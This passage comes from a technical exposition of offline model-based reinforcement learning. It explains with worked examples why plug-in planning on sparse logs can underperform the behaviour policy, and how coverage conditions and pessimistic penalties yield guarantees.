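A single decision is enough to produce a loss against the behaviour policy. Suppose that there is one state, that every action either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0, and that the process then ends. One familiar action succeeds half the time. Ten rare actions succeed 10% of the time each. The behaviour policy takes the familiar action with probability 0.9 and each rare action with probability 0.01, so it is worth

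0.9 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The best policy always takes the familiar action and is worth 0.5.

Suppose the log has 100 decisions and contains every action exactly as often as expected, which means 90 trials of the familiar action and one of each rare action. The estimate for the familiar action is close to 0.5. The estimate for each rare action is 1 if its only trial succeeded and 0 if it failed. All ten fail with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, and the planner then chooses the familiar action, worth 0.5. In the other 65% of logs, at least one rare action has a perfect record. The planner chooses it (or any one of them, if there are several) and gets a policy worth 0.1. The average value of the planned policy is

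0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24,

or about half of what the behaviour policy earns. In the model, the planned policy has an average value of 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 1 ≈ 0.83.

All the estimates in this example are unbiased, so the estimate for a rare action averages 0.1, the true value. The model also gives the behaviour policy its correct value on average, because the ten rare actions together have one success on average and each carries a weight of only 0.01. Simulating the behaviour policy in the model, as the AI Clinician's developers did, would therefore not reveal a problem.

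The calculation makes two simplifications. It involves only one decision, so errors cannot build up over time. It also assumes that all the rare actions are bad, which is an extreme version of what a competent behaviour policy would produce. If some of them were better than the familiar action, a perfect record would sometimes reflect a real improvement, and the average loss would be smaller or could turn into a gain. The exact estimate for the familiar action does not affect the result as long as its 90 trials include at least one success and one failure.

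The least realistic assumption is that the log contains every rare action exactly once. In a real log of 100 decisions, some of the ten rare actions would be missing and others would appear two or three times. A missing action does no harm under pessimistic filling, and two trials of a rare action both succeed only 1% of the time. Letting the counts vary therefore raises the planned policy's average value from 0.24 to about 0.36, still well below the behaviour policy's 0.46.

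### Why more data can make the plan worse

If a pair comes up with probability p at each of n independent draws, the probability that it has come up exactly once is

np(1 − p)^(n−1).

One more draw multiplies this probability by (n + 1)(1 − p)/n, which is greater than 1 as long as n is below (1 − p)/p. The probability therefore rises until n is about 1/p and then falls. For p = 0.01, it is 0.09 after 10 draws, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.001 after 1,000. The peak is about 0.37 for any small p, but a rarer pair reaches this peak in a larger log.

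Under pessimistic filling, this rise can lower the value of the planned policy. The planner avoids a pair until its first observation, which replaces −V_max with the outcome of that one trial. If the trial went well, the pair then looks certain to succeed, and it usually takes several more observations to bring the estimate down.

The table shows this for the eleven actions with random counts. It treats the ten rare counts as independent, and assumes that the familiar action's estimate is exactly 0.5 and that the planner chooses that action in a tie. The last column shows what happens if the programmer instead gives unvisited pairs the highest possible value.

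| Decisions in the log | Chance that a given rare action appears exactly once | Average value of planned policy, pessimistic filling | Average value of planned policy, optimistic filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.465 | 0.100 |
| 30 | 0.224 | 0.418 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.364 | 0.102 |
| 300 | 0.149 | 0.410 | 0.285 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

With 10 decisions and pessimistic filling, the planned policy is about as good as the behaviour policy, which is worth 0.46. Most of the rare actions are missing from the log, so the planner usually takes the familiar one. With 100 decisions, the planned policy is clearly worse. It overtakes the behaviour policy and stays ahead only when the log is large enough to contain every rare action several times. Optimistic filling produces no such dip, because the planner chooses untried actions from the start and more data can only improve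 a policy that is already as bad as possible.

A larger problem contains pairs with many different values of p, and the pairs with each value reach their peak at a different log size. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, the pairs most likely to appear exactly once are those with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a given trajectory. Collecting more data makes the estimates for these pairs more reliable, but it also adds rarer pairs that have been seen only once.

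How much harm a rare state-action pair does depends on why it is rare. If few trajectories reach the state, a bad choice there has little effect on average return, unless the new policy visits it more often than the behaviour policy did. If every trajectory passes through the state but the behaviour policy almost never takes the action, a bad choice affects every run.

This explanation fits the gridworld results of Laroche and colleagues, in which the mean performance of plug-in planning does not rise steadily with the size of the log. They attribute its poor results with large logs to pairs observed only once or twice, which lead to policies "falsely taking advantage of those chimaeras". The explanation also fits their finding that the irregularity disappears when a uniformly random policy collects the data. With four equally likely actions, the chance that a given action has appeared exactly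 once peaks after three or four visits to the state, and most states that matter will have been visited more often than that even in the smallest logs.

The comparison does not show that single observations are the cause, though, because changing the policy that collects the data changes all the counts and also removes the tendency of the rare actions to be the bad ones. A cleaner test would keep the same logs and change only how the planner treats pairs with low counts.

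## When the overestimate exceeds the apparent gain

In the model, the planned policy always scores at least as high as the behaviour policy. This apparent gain combines the real difference between the two policies with model errors that happen to favour the planned policy. When the overestimate from these errors is larger than the apparent gain, the planned policy does worse than the behaviour policy in the real environment.

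### Splitting the difference

Adding and subtracting the values of both policies in the model splits the real difference between them into three parts:

ρ(π̂, M) − ρ(β, M) =

− [ρ(π̂, M̂) − ρ(π̂, M)], the planned policy's overestimate,

+ [ρ(π̂, M̂) − ρ(β, M̂)], the apparent gain,

+ [ρ(β, M̂) − ρ(β, M)], the behaviour policy's overestimate.

The apparent gain is never negative. The planned policy does worse than the behaviour policy exactly when its overestimate exceeds the apparent gain plus the behaviour policy's overestimate.

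The table shows the split for two earlier examples. The pump figures are for the log in which the pump survived both trials at high speed. The figures for the eleven actions are averages over logs with one trial of each rare action.

| Example | Planned policy's overestimate | Apparent gain | Compared policy's overestimate | Real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, against the operators | 18.62 | 13.87 | 0.38 | −4.37 |
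| Eleven actions, against the behaviour policy | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Eleven actions, against random choice | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0 | +0.10 |

The last two rows use the same logs and planned policies but different baselines. The planned policies have an average value of 0.24, which is better than choosing uniformly among the eleven actions (about 0.14) but much worse than the behaviour policy (0.46).

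In the mail-order data of Mannor and colleagues, by contrast, the overestimate was smaller than the apparent gain. The best mailing policy was worth about $5 more per customer than the company's own, so the apparent gain was at least about $5 on average. The overestimate was only about $2.10, which left a real improvement.

### What one wrong entry costs

The size of an overestimate depends on how wrong the model is about each state-action pair and on how often the policy uses that pair. To see how the two combine, take any fixed policy π, and let V̂ be its value in the model and V its real value. Each satisfies the same kind of equation: the value of a state is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract γ times the real expectation of V̂. The result is

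V̂(s) − V(s) = g(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) [V̂(s′) − V(s′)],

where P(s′|s) is the real chance of moving from s to s′ under π, and g(s) is the average, over the actions π takes in s, of

g(s,a) = R̂(s,a) − R(s,a) + γ Σ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′).

This is the error from a single use of the pair: the reward is wrong by some amount, and the model sends the process to states that are too good or too bad. The remaining part of the equation is the same difference one step later, so the same equation applies to it again. Repeating this indefinitely gives

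ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π, M) = Σ d(s,a) g(s,a),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and d(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes a in s in the real environment. Petrik and colleagues prove the same relation in matrix form.

In the pump example, the model is wrong only about high speed, which always succeeds in the model but succeeds half the time in reality. Under the planned policy, a working pump has a value of 20 in the model and a broken one 14, so each use of high speed adds an error of 0.9 × 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 2.7. The planned policy uses high speed 6.9 times (discounted), so its overestimate is 6.9 × 2.7 = 18.6. Each use adds almost as much error under the operators' policy, about 2.1, but the operators use high speed only 0.18 times, so their policy's overestimate is 0.38.

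### Why the behaviour policy's overestimate is usually small

Because the behaviour policy produced the log, it seldom uses the state-action pairs whose estimates are least reliable. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, one pair might occur once in every trajectory and another only once in the whole log. Estimation errors shrink roughly with the square root of the count, so if the typical error for the rare pair is 1 unit, the typical error for the common pair is 0.01. Ignoring discounting, the common pair contributes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the behaviour policy's overestimate, and the rare pair contributes 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. If a planned policy takes the rare action in every trajectory, the rare pair contributes 1 to that policy's overestimate.

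The behaviour policy was chosen before the data were collected, so it was not selected because of lucky errors in the model. The model can overestimate or underestimate its return, and the error may still be noticeable when the log is short.

Petrik and colleagues go further in one of their algorithms and assume that the model makes no error about the behaviour policy's actions. Their reasons are that the data often come from running that policy, and that errors in the transition probabilities often affect the old and new policies alike and so cancel when one policy's return is subtracted from the other's. In one of their examples, both policies end up in the same poorly known state, whose return could be anything from −10 to 10, and the new policy earns 1 more along the way. Comparing the new policy's worst case, −9, with the old policy's best case, 10, means rejecting an improvement that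 is certain.

Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption is very restrictive. If the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action in every state, assuming no error about its actions means assuming no error anywhere, and the algorithm becomes plug-in planning again. The objection is sound, because in the pump example the model's value estimate for the operators' policy is almost correct while its predictions about high speed are badly wrong.

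The first of the two reasons also depends on which policy collected the data. In the grid experiment of Petrik and colleagues, a uniformly random policy collects the data and a different policy serves as the baseline, so the model is not guaranteed to be most accurate in the states the baseline visits.

### Why a good behaviour policy is hard to beat

No policy can improve on the behaviour policy by more than the room that is left, which is ρ(π*, M) − ρ(β, M), where π* is the optimal policy. Putting this limit into the three-part split gives

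planned policy's overestimate ≥ apparent gain + behaviour policy's overestimate − room for improvement.

If the behaviour policy is already optimal, it cannot be improved, so none of the apparent gain is real. The pump operators' policy is close to optimal. The real gain over it could not have been more than 0.12, while the apparent gain under the model was 13.87.

A poor behaviour policy leaves more room for improvement, so a planned policy can outperform it even when the planned policy's value is greatly overestimated. Laroche and colleagues find this in randomly generated problems, where plug-in planning improves safely on a bad behaviour policy but not on a very good one. Good behaviour policies are also harder to improve on because they tend to leave more gaps in the log.

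An analyst with a single log knows the apparent gain but not the room for improvement, so cannot tell how much of the gain is real. A guarantee given in advance requires an upper bound on the overestimate.

### The simulation lemma

The standard limit is the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a policy's value can differ between two similar environments. Kearns and Singh introduced it in work on exploration published in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states a modern version. Suppose that all rewards, real and estimated, lie between 0 and 1, no estimated reward is wrong by more than ε_R, and no row of estimated transition probabilities is wrong by more than ε_T in L1 distance. The proof has three steps.

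1. The real and the estimated probabilities both add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0. Subtracting a constant from every V̂(s′) therefore leaves Σ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′) unchanged. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). After subtracting the midpoint, none is larger in size than 1/(2(1 − γ)), so the sum is at most ε_T/(2(1 − γ)).

2. The error from a single use of a pair, g(s,a), is then at most ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) in size.

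3. A policy makes one decision per step, so its discounted uses of all pairs add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The proof that Lobel and Parr reproduce uses a recursion instead of counting uses, and arrives at the same constants.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is often called the horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter, such as 20 for γ = 0.95. The horizon multiplies errors in rewards once, since the same wrong reward can recur at every step. It multiplies errors in transitions twice, since they too can recur at every step and each one affects the predicted rewards at all later steps.

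The lemma can be far too cautious. At γ = 0.95, an L1 error of 0.1 gives a bound of 19, when the largest possible return is 20. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the way the proof adds up errors. It allows another ε_T of probability to go wrong at every step, and after enough steps that adds up to more than all the probability there is. They measure instead how much the real and the predicted distributions over states still have in common. This overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. The resulting bound is

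|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also construct a pair of two-state environments that reach this bound exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions.

The overestimate can reach the bound of Lobel and Parr simply because the data contain no breakdown. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and has a 5% chance of breaking down permanently after each step. If the log contains ten steps of operation, there is a 60% chance that none of them ended in a breakdown. In that case, the model predicts that the machine will run forever. Its L1 error is |1 − 0.95| + |0 − 0.05| = 0.1, and the overestimate equals the bound.

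| Discount factor | Horizon | Value in the model | Real value | Overestimate | Limit from the older lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 6.90 | 3.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 10.26 | 9.74 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 16.81 | 83.19 | 495 |

The same missing 5% accounts for about 5% of the predicted value at a horizon of 2 and 83% at a horizon of 100. The older lemma is useless in practice for large discount factors, since it allows an error of 495 in a value that cannot exceed 100. The sharper bound is not reassuring either, because a short log can easily produce the errors it permits.

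### Many decisions, many chances to go wrong

In the machine example, a single wrong entry does damage at every step. A policy can also meet different errors one after another. Call an action a false favourite if the planner prefers it to a better action because of an estimation error. If every decision on a path has a 5% chance of involving a false favourite, and these chances are independent, a path of ten decisions meets at least one with probability

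1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

For twenty decisions, the probability is 0.64. An error rate that looks tolerable for one decision therefore affects most long paths.

Independence is a convenient assumption that real problems violate in two ways. If the path keeps returning to the same state, as the pump does, there is only one entry to get wrong, so the policy errs either every time or never. Value iteration also passes a high estimate back to the states that lead to it, so a chance overestimate can steer the policy towards it from several steps away. Because the planned policy heads for the states that look best in the model rather than following an average path, it will meet more false favourites than the 5% rate suggests.

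When the model wrongly ranks an action as best, the harm from choosing it depends on how much more the better action would have earned. If the chosen action is nearly as good as the best one, the policy loses almost no return, and twenty such mistakes may reduce return less than a single mistake that leads to a breakdown.

### The guarantee for plug-in planning

Petrik and colleagues turn a limit on the model's error into a guarantee by comparing the planned policy with the optimal one. The same split applies, with π* in place of β. The planned policy scores at least as high as π* in the model, so leaving out that difference can only enlarge the loss, and

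ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π̂, M) ≤ [ρ(π̂, M̂) − ρ(π̂, M)] + [ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π*, M̂)].

Each bracket compares one policy across two environments, so the simulation lemma applies. Petrik and colleagues take the rewards as known and between −R_max and R_max, and let e be the largest L1 error of any state-action pair. Each bracket is then at most γR_max e/(1 − γ)², and the loss is at most twice that.

The remaining step is to replace e with the bound on the L1 distance in terms of the count. Laroche and colleagues state the result as a requirement on the log. If every state-action pair satisfies

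N(s,a) ≥ [8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ

ρ(π̂, M) ≥ ρ(π*, M) − ζ ≥ ρ(β, M) − ζ.

The requirement applies even to state-action pairs that neither policy would use. Halving the margin ζ quadruples the required count, as does doubling the horizon if ζ stays the same fraction of V_max.

### What the guarantee asks for in a small problem

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, supply figures for Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat should stay close to a waterfall without going over it. It has 25 states and 5 actions. They use a discount factor of 0.95, a margin of 8 and a failure probability of 0.05, and put V_max at about 20 after shifting the rewards so that values centre on zero. With these inputs, the fraction in the requirement is

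8 × 20² / (8² × 0.05²) = 20,000,

and the logarithm of 2 × 25 × 5 × 2^25 / 0.05 is about 25.85. The guarantee for plug-in planning therefore needs about 517,000 visits to every pair.

There are 125 state-action pairs, so a log that covered them equally would still need about 65 million steps. The behaviour policy in this experiment covers them unevenly because it picks a random action only 20% of the time, which gives each unfavoured action a probability of 4%. Each state therefore needs about 13 million visits, or 323 million steps in total if the policy visits the states equally often.

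The guarantee keeps the planned policy's value within 8 of the optimal policy's, which is 43.1 in this benchmark. A user who knew that figure could conclude that the planned policy is worth at least 35.1, well above the behaviour policy's 29.5. A margin of 13.6 would be enough to rule out any loss relative to the behaviour policy, and achieving it takes about 179,000 visits per pair. In a real application nobody knows the optimal value, so the user can conclude only that the planned policy is worth at most 8 less than the behaviour policy. That leaves a value of at least 21.5, compared with 20.7 for purely random actions.

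Scholl and colleagues give a different number, 1,832,114, for a related guarantee on the corrected algorithm of Laroche and colleagues. That algorithm copies the behaviour policy at every state-action pair whose count is below a threshold, so only the pairs where the new policy departs from the old one need that many visits. The constant in the formula is 32 instead of 8 because the proof allows for twice as much error in each policy's value. Laroche and colleagues suspect that this factor of two is unnecessary but have not proved it. The printed number comes from entering 0.95 instead of 0.05 as the failure probability. The stated inputs give about 2.07 million.

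The slip does not affect Scholl and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm would return the behaviour policy unless the log held far more than 10 million observations. Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that even with their tighter bounds, a problem with 100 states can require more than 10 million samples per state-action pair for a margin of a tenth of V_max.

### An unmet requirement does not prove a loss

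The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that every pair is estimated as badly as the bound allows, that every error is in the harmful direction, and that the errors affect the policy throughout the horizon. Plug-in planning may still do well with a log that doesn't meet the requirement.

The pump example shows how large the gap can be. Shifting the rewards by a constant puts them between −3 and 3, so V_max is 30 at a discount factor of 0.9. A margin of 4 is enough to exclude the policy of always running at high speed, which is 4.5 worse than the best policy. With 2 states, 2 actions and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula requires about 291,000 trials of every state-action pair. Yet if the estimates for normal speed and repair are exact, fifty trials of high speed lead to the best policy in 98.4% of logs.

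Other guarantees of this type also look loose in experiments. Scholl and colleagues tested their own algorithm, which limits how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy. They configured it to guarantee a policy value of at least 21.5 in at least 99% of runs. The bound held in all 10,000 runs. With logs of a million steps, even the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1. Because the algorithm keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy, we can infer little from these results about the safety of plug-in planning.

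The guarantee for plug-in planning covers only logs that are certainly large enough. It never covers sparse logs, where the outcome depends on which state-action pairs the planned policy uses and how good the behaviour policy was.

### Planning with a shorter horizon

Since the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, one possible remedy is to plan with a smaller discount factor γ than the one that measures performance. Reducing γ from 0.95 to 0.9 cuts the factor 1/(1 − γ)² from 400 to 100. But the planner then gives too little weight to later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return falls from 20 to 10, so the plan can neglect up to 10 units of real return.

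Suppose a policy can collect a reward of 0.5 immediately or take a route that ends ten steps later in a reward of 1 if the last action succeeds. That action has a 10% chance of success, but the log contains only one trial of it, which succeeded, so the maximum-likelihood model predicts that it always succeeds. At γ = 0.95, the route's estimated value is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60, so the planner chooses it, although its real value is about 0.06. With a planning discount of 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.35, and the planner correctly chooses the immediate reward.

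Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis analysed this effect in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), which treats the planning horizon as a way to control overfitting. With a discount factor of zero, the immediate rewards alone determine the plan. As the discount factor rises, more policies are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities, so the planner is more likely to choose a policy because of a chance error in the model. They predict that the best planning horizon is shorter when the model is estimated from less data, and their experimental results support this.

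However, a shorter horizon reduces the weight of distant rewards regardless of how well the data support them. In the example with the two routes, the planner would still reject the distant reward if ten thousand trials had shown it to be certain. In the pump example, a shorter horizon makes matters worse, because the benefit of high speed is immediate and the repair bill comes later. With a planning discount below about 0.53, the planner chooses high speed even when the model is perfect.

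## How much coverage makes plug-in planning reliable

In the eleven-action problem, planning from 300 decisions logged under the behaviour policy gave a policy worth about 0.41 on average, less than the behaviour policy's 0.46. With 27 trials of each action instead (297 decisions), the planner picks a bad action in fewer than 0.4% of logs, even if every tie is broken against the good action, and the planned policy is worth almost exactly 0.5, the best possible value. The planner counts outcomes and maximises in the same way in both cases, so the improvement comes from spreading the trials evenly over the actions.

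### Equal numbers of samples

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, prove a general result of this kind. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair, and it requests exactly N samples of every pair. The rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and γ is at least 1/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, plug-in planning then gives a policy within ε of the optimal value in every state, provided that

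N ≥ cγ log(c|S||A| / ((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Here c is an unspecified constant, and ε can be at most 1/√(1 − γ), or about 4.5 when γ = 0.95. For ε up to 1, known lower bounds show that no method can give the same guarantee with substantially fewer samples. If the counts are equal, another method can therefore improve on plug-in planning only by constant and logarithmic factors in the worst case.

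The older guarantee, which required 517,000 visits per state-action pair in Wet Chicken, needs a count per pair that grows in proportion to the number of states. The newer guarantee needs a count that grows only with the logarithm of that number. It can hold even when there are too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 states with equal probability and the learner draws 100 samples. At least 900 next states are then missing from the model, so the L1 error is at least 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. But planning uses the transition probabilities only to average the values of the next states, and an average over 100 random draws can be quite accurate.

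The proof is difficult because the model's values V̂ depend on the same samples as its transition probabilities P̂. If V̂ were fixed in advance, a standard inequality would bound the error Σ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′). The older proof handles the dependence by covering all 2^|S| sets of next states at once, which introduces its factor of |S|.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by altering the model at one state s, so that a process entering s stays there and collects a fixed total value u. Values in the altered model do not depend on the samples taken at s, so they are independent of the estimate P̂(·|s,a), and the standard inequality applies. If u equals V̂(s), the altered model has the same values as the original. Nobody knows V̂(s) beforehand, but changing u changes no value by more than the change in u, so a grid of about 1/(1 − γ)² candidates is enough. For γ = 0.95 that is 400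 candidates, however many states there are, whereas 25 states have more than 33 million subsets. A finer treatment of the variance also saves one factor of the horizon.

### Why a policy rarely samples pairs equally

Sampling every state-action pair equally requires a simulator, because a policy run in the real environment has to reach a state before it can try an action there. In a chain of ten states with four actions each, where only one action per state leads onward and the others lead to a dead end, a uniformly random policy completes the chain about once in a million episodes (4^10 = 1,048,576).

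Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use environments of this type to show that the problem is unavoidable. If someone must choose the logging policy without knowing the environment, finding a policy within ε of the optimum takes on the order of

|A|^min(|S|−1, H) / ε²

episodes in the worst case, where H is the length of an episode. The uniformly random policy is the best choice. Plug-in planning on its log comes close to this limit, so the exponential cost comes from how the data were collected.

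Xiao, Lee and colleagues prove that even when the logging policy is nearly optimal, halving its distance from the optimum can take exponentially many episodes, because the remaining improvement may lie behind such a chain. But the theorem is about finding a near-optimal policy, so it does not imply that sparse data must lead to a policy worse than the logging policy.

### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

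Let μ(s,a) be the share of logged steps at which the pair (s,a) occurs, and let d^π(s,a) be the same share for a policy π, with later steps discounted. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient C^π as the smallest number that satisfies

d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C^π

for every pair. It is 1 if the log visits pairs in the same proportions as π, and infinite if π uses a pair that the log can never contain. Single-policy coverage means that the coefficient C* of an optimal policy is finite. All-policy coverage means that the largest coefficient of any policy is finite, which is a much stronger requirement.

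The factory pump has two states and three state-action pairs. For simplicity, we assume that each pair has the same discounted share in the log as under the operators' policy.

| Pair | Share in the log | Share, always normal speed | Ratio | Share, always high speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, normal speed | 0.893 | 0.917 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Working, high speed | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 0.690 | 37.8 |
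| Broken, repair | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.93 | 0.310 | 3.5 |

Always running at normal speed is optimal, so C* is 1.03, almost the best possible. The all-policy coefficient is 37.8, because of the policy that plug-in planning chose after two lucky trials. If the log had equal numbers of all three pairs, both coefficients would be 2.75. It would cover the optimal policy less well than the operators' log, but it would contain enough high-speed trials to estimate how often the pump breaks down.

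The coefficient also measures the mismatch between fitting a model and planning with it. Maximum likelihood fits the model to the pairs in the log, while the planned policy relies on the model wherever it goes. If g(s,a) is the error from a single use of a pair, as in the formula for a policy's overestimate, then

Σ d^π(s,a) |g(s,a)| ≤ C^π Σ μ(s,a) |g(s,a)|.

In the pump example, the only wrong entry is the one for high speed, with an error of 2.7 per use. Over the log, the error averages 0.018 × 2.7 ≈ 0.05 per step, so checking the model's average error on logged steps would suggest that the model is accurate. Under the planned policy, the error averages 0.69 × 2.7 ≈ 1.9 per step, 38 times as large. In a table of separate counts, this mismatch between the log and the planned policy leaves the entries that the plan depends on with too few observations, but it does not bias individual entries.

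### A well-covered best action that the planner misses

Single-policy coverage is not enough for plug-in planning. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this with a single-decision problem in which the best action makes up 10/11 of the log on average, so that C* = 1.1. For a log of N decisions, the problem has N³ actions. The best action always gives the same reward. Each of the others gives a slightly larger reward half the time and nothing otherwise.

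Suppose N = 500, which gives 125 million actions. The best action always gives a reward of 0.8, while each of the others gives 0.84 or 0 with equal probability, for an expected reward of 0.42. A typical log contains about 455 trials of the best action and 45 trials of others. With so many actions available, those 45 trials almost certainly all involve different actions. About half of them gave 0.84, and the model predicts that the actions tried in those cases always will. The planner therefore chooses one of these actions over the best action, whose estimated reward is exactly 0.8. It would choose correctly only if all 45 trials had given 0.

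The planned policy has a value of 0.42, compared with 0.8 for the best action. Rashidinejad and colleagues make only that comparison, but the planned policy also falls well below the behaviour policy, whose value is 10/11 × 0.8 + 1/11 × 0.42 ≈ 0.77. Plug-in planning loses almost half of the behaviour policy's value, even though its estimate of the best action's value from the log is exact.

Having 125 million actions for 500 decisions is extreme. In any fixed problem, plug-in planning would stop making the mistake once the log was long enough, but the construction adds actions as the log grows, so for every log length there is a problem where plug-in planning fails. The eleven-action problem shows a similar loss with far fewer actions.

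### Comparing lower bounds instead of estimates

Rashidinejad and colleagues fix this failure while keeping the observed averages. They subtract a penalty

b(a) = √[ log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ]

from the estimate r̂(a) of each action and choose the action with the highest result, which is a lower confidence bound on its value. An untried action gets an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1.

With δ = 1/500, the penalty is 0.17 for the best action, which has 455 trials, and 3.57 for an action tried once. The lower bounds are 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63 for the best action, −2.73 for a lucky rare action and −1 for an untried one, so the rule chooses the best action. A rare action would need about 300 trials, all paying 0.84, to overtake it.

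The guarantee takes three steps. Let r(a) be the real value of action a and â the chosen action, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. Then for any action a,

r(a) ≤ r̂(a) + b(a) = [r̂(a) − b(a)] + 2b(a) ≤ [r̂(â) − b(â)] + 2b(a) ≤ r(â) + 2b(a).

The second inequality holds because â has the highest lower bound. Only the penalty for a remains, so the chosen action can be much worse than a only if the log contains little data about a itself.

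A version of this inequality appears in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) restate it in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and suspect it was already common knowledge.

Since the inequality holds for every action, we can also average it over the behaviour policy's choices. The chosen action is then worse than the behaviour policy by at most 2 Σ β(a) b(a), where β(a) is the probability of action a under the behaviour policy. Actions with large penalties get little weight in this sum. For plug-in planning, the same argument gives the bound Σ β(a) b(a) + b(â), and â may be the action with the largest penalty.

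In the eleven-action problem, with δ = 0.01 and 10,000 decisions in the expected proportions, the upper bounds on the loss are 0.08 for the penalised rule and 0.23 for plug-in planning. With 100 decisions, both bounds exceed the 0.46 that the behaviour policy earns, so they guarantee nothing, even though the penalised rule still picks the familiar action. The argument helps identify which errors matter, but it can't show that a sparse log is sufficient for reliable planning.

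A penalty is not always the best correction. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the log, the error from choosing the most frequent action shrinks exponentially as the log grows. No single setting of their penalty is optimal both in this case and when the best action is rarer. But choosing the most frequent action fails completely if a worse action is more common.

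### Long decision problems

For many-step problems, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split a policy's shortfall from the optimum into three parts. The first, spurious correlation, is the overestimate of the planned policy's value. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, is the estimation error along the optimal policy's path. The third, optimisation error, cannot add to the shortfall if the planner maximises the estimated values.

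Subtracting a large enough penalty makes every estimate too low with high probability, so the planned policy can no longer gain from overestimates and the first part disappears. The second part remains, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid it. Buckman and colleagues argue that pessimism matters when coverage is poor. Jin and colleagues prove that it is close to optimal for a class of problems with linear structure. They assume nothing about coverage, only that the logged rewards and transitions came from the environment.

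Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find how much data this takes in finite problems. They run value iteration on the maximum-likelihood model with a penalty that depends on the variance of the next state's value. The table compares the main results without constants and logarithms.

| Source | Data | Planning | Amount of data sufficient for an error of ε |
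|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Every pair equally often | Plug-in | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples |
| Xiao, Lee and colleagues | Uniformly random policy | Plug-in | \|S\|³\|A\|^(min(H,\|S\|)+2) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) episodes |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | One optimal policy covered | With penalty | \|S\|C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples |
| Li and colleagues | One optimal policy covered | With penalty | \|S\|C* / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples |

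At γ = 0.95, the newest bound is 400 times smaller than the one from Rashidinejad and colleagues. It also matches a lower bound for every possible ε, including the large values that are the best guarantee possible with a small dataset. The bound for an earlier penalised form of Q-learning had the same leading term, but that method reached the optimal rate only with more than about |S|C*/(1 − γ)⁵ samples, which is 3.2 million times |S|C* at this discount factor.

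Li and colleagues plan with the same kind of maximum-likelihood model as plug-in planning, so that model is good enough even when coverage is very uneven. Plug-in planning fails under such coverage because it compares estimates without considering how many samples each one is based on.

### The case that no rule is better

Xiao, Wu and colleagues challenge the claim that pessimism is optimal. They study a single decision with k actions and consider every rule that picks the action with the highest

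r̂(a) + α / √N(a).

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 gives plug-in planning. A rule's regret is how far its chosen action falls short of the best one on average. The minimax criterion judges a rule by its largest regret over all environments, with the counts held fixed. No rule can get this worst-case regret below the order of 1/√N_min, where N_min is the smallest count, and every rule with a moderate α achieves that order up to a logarithmic factor.

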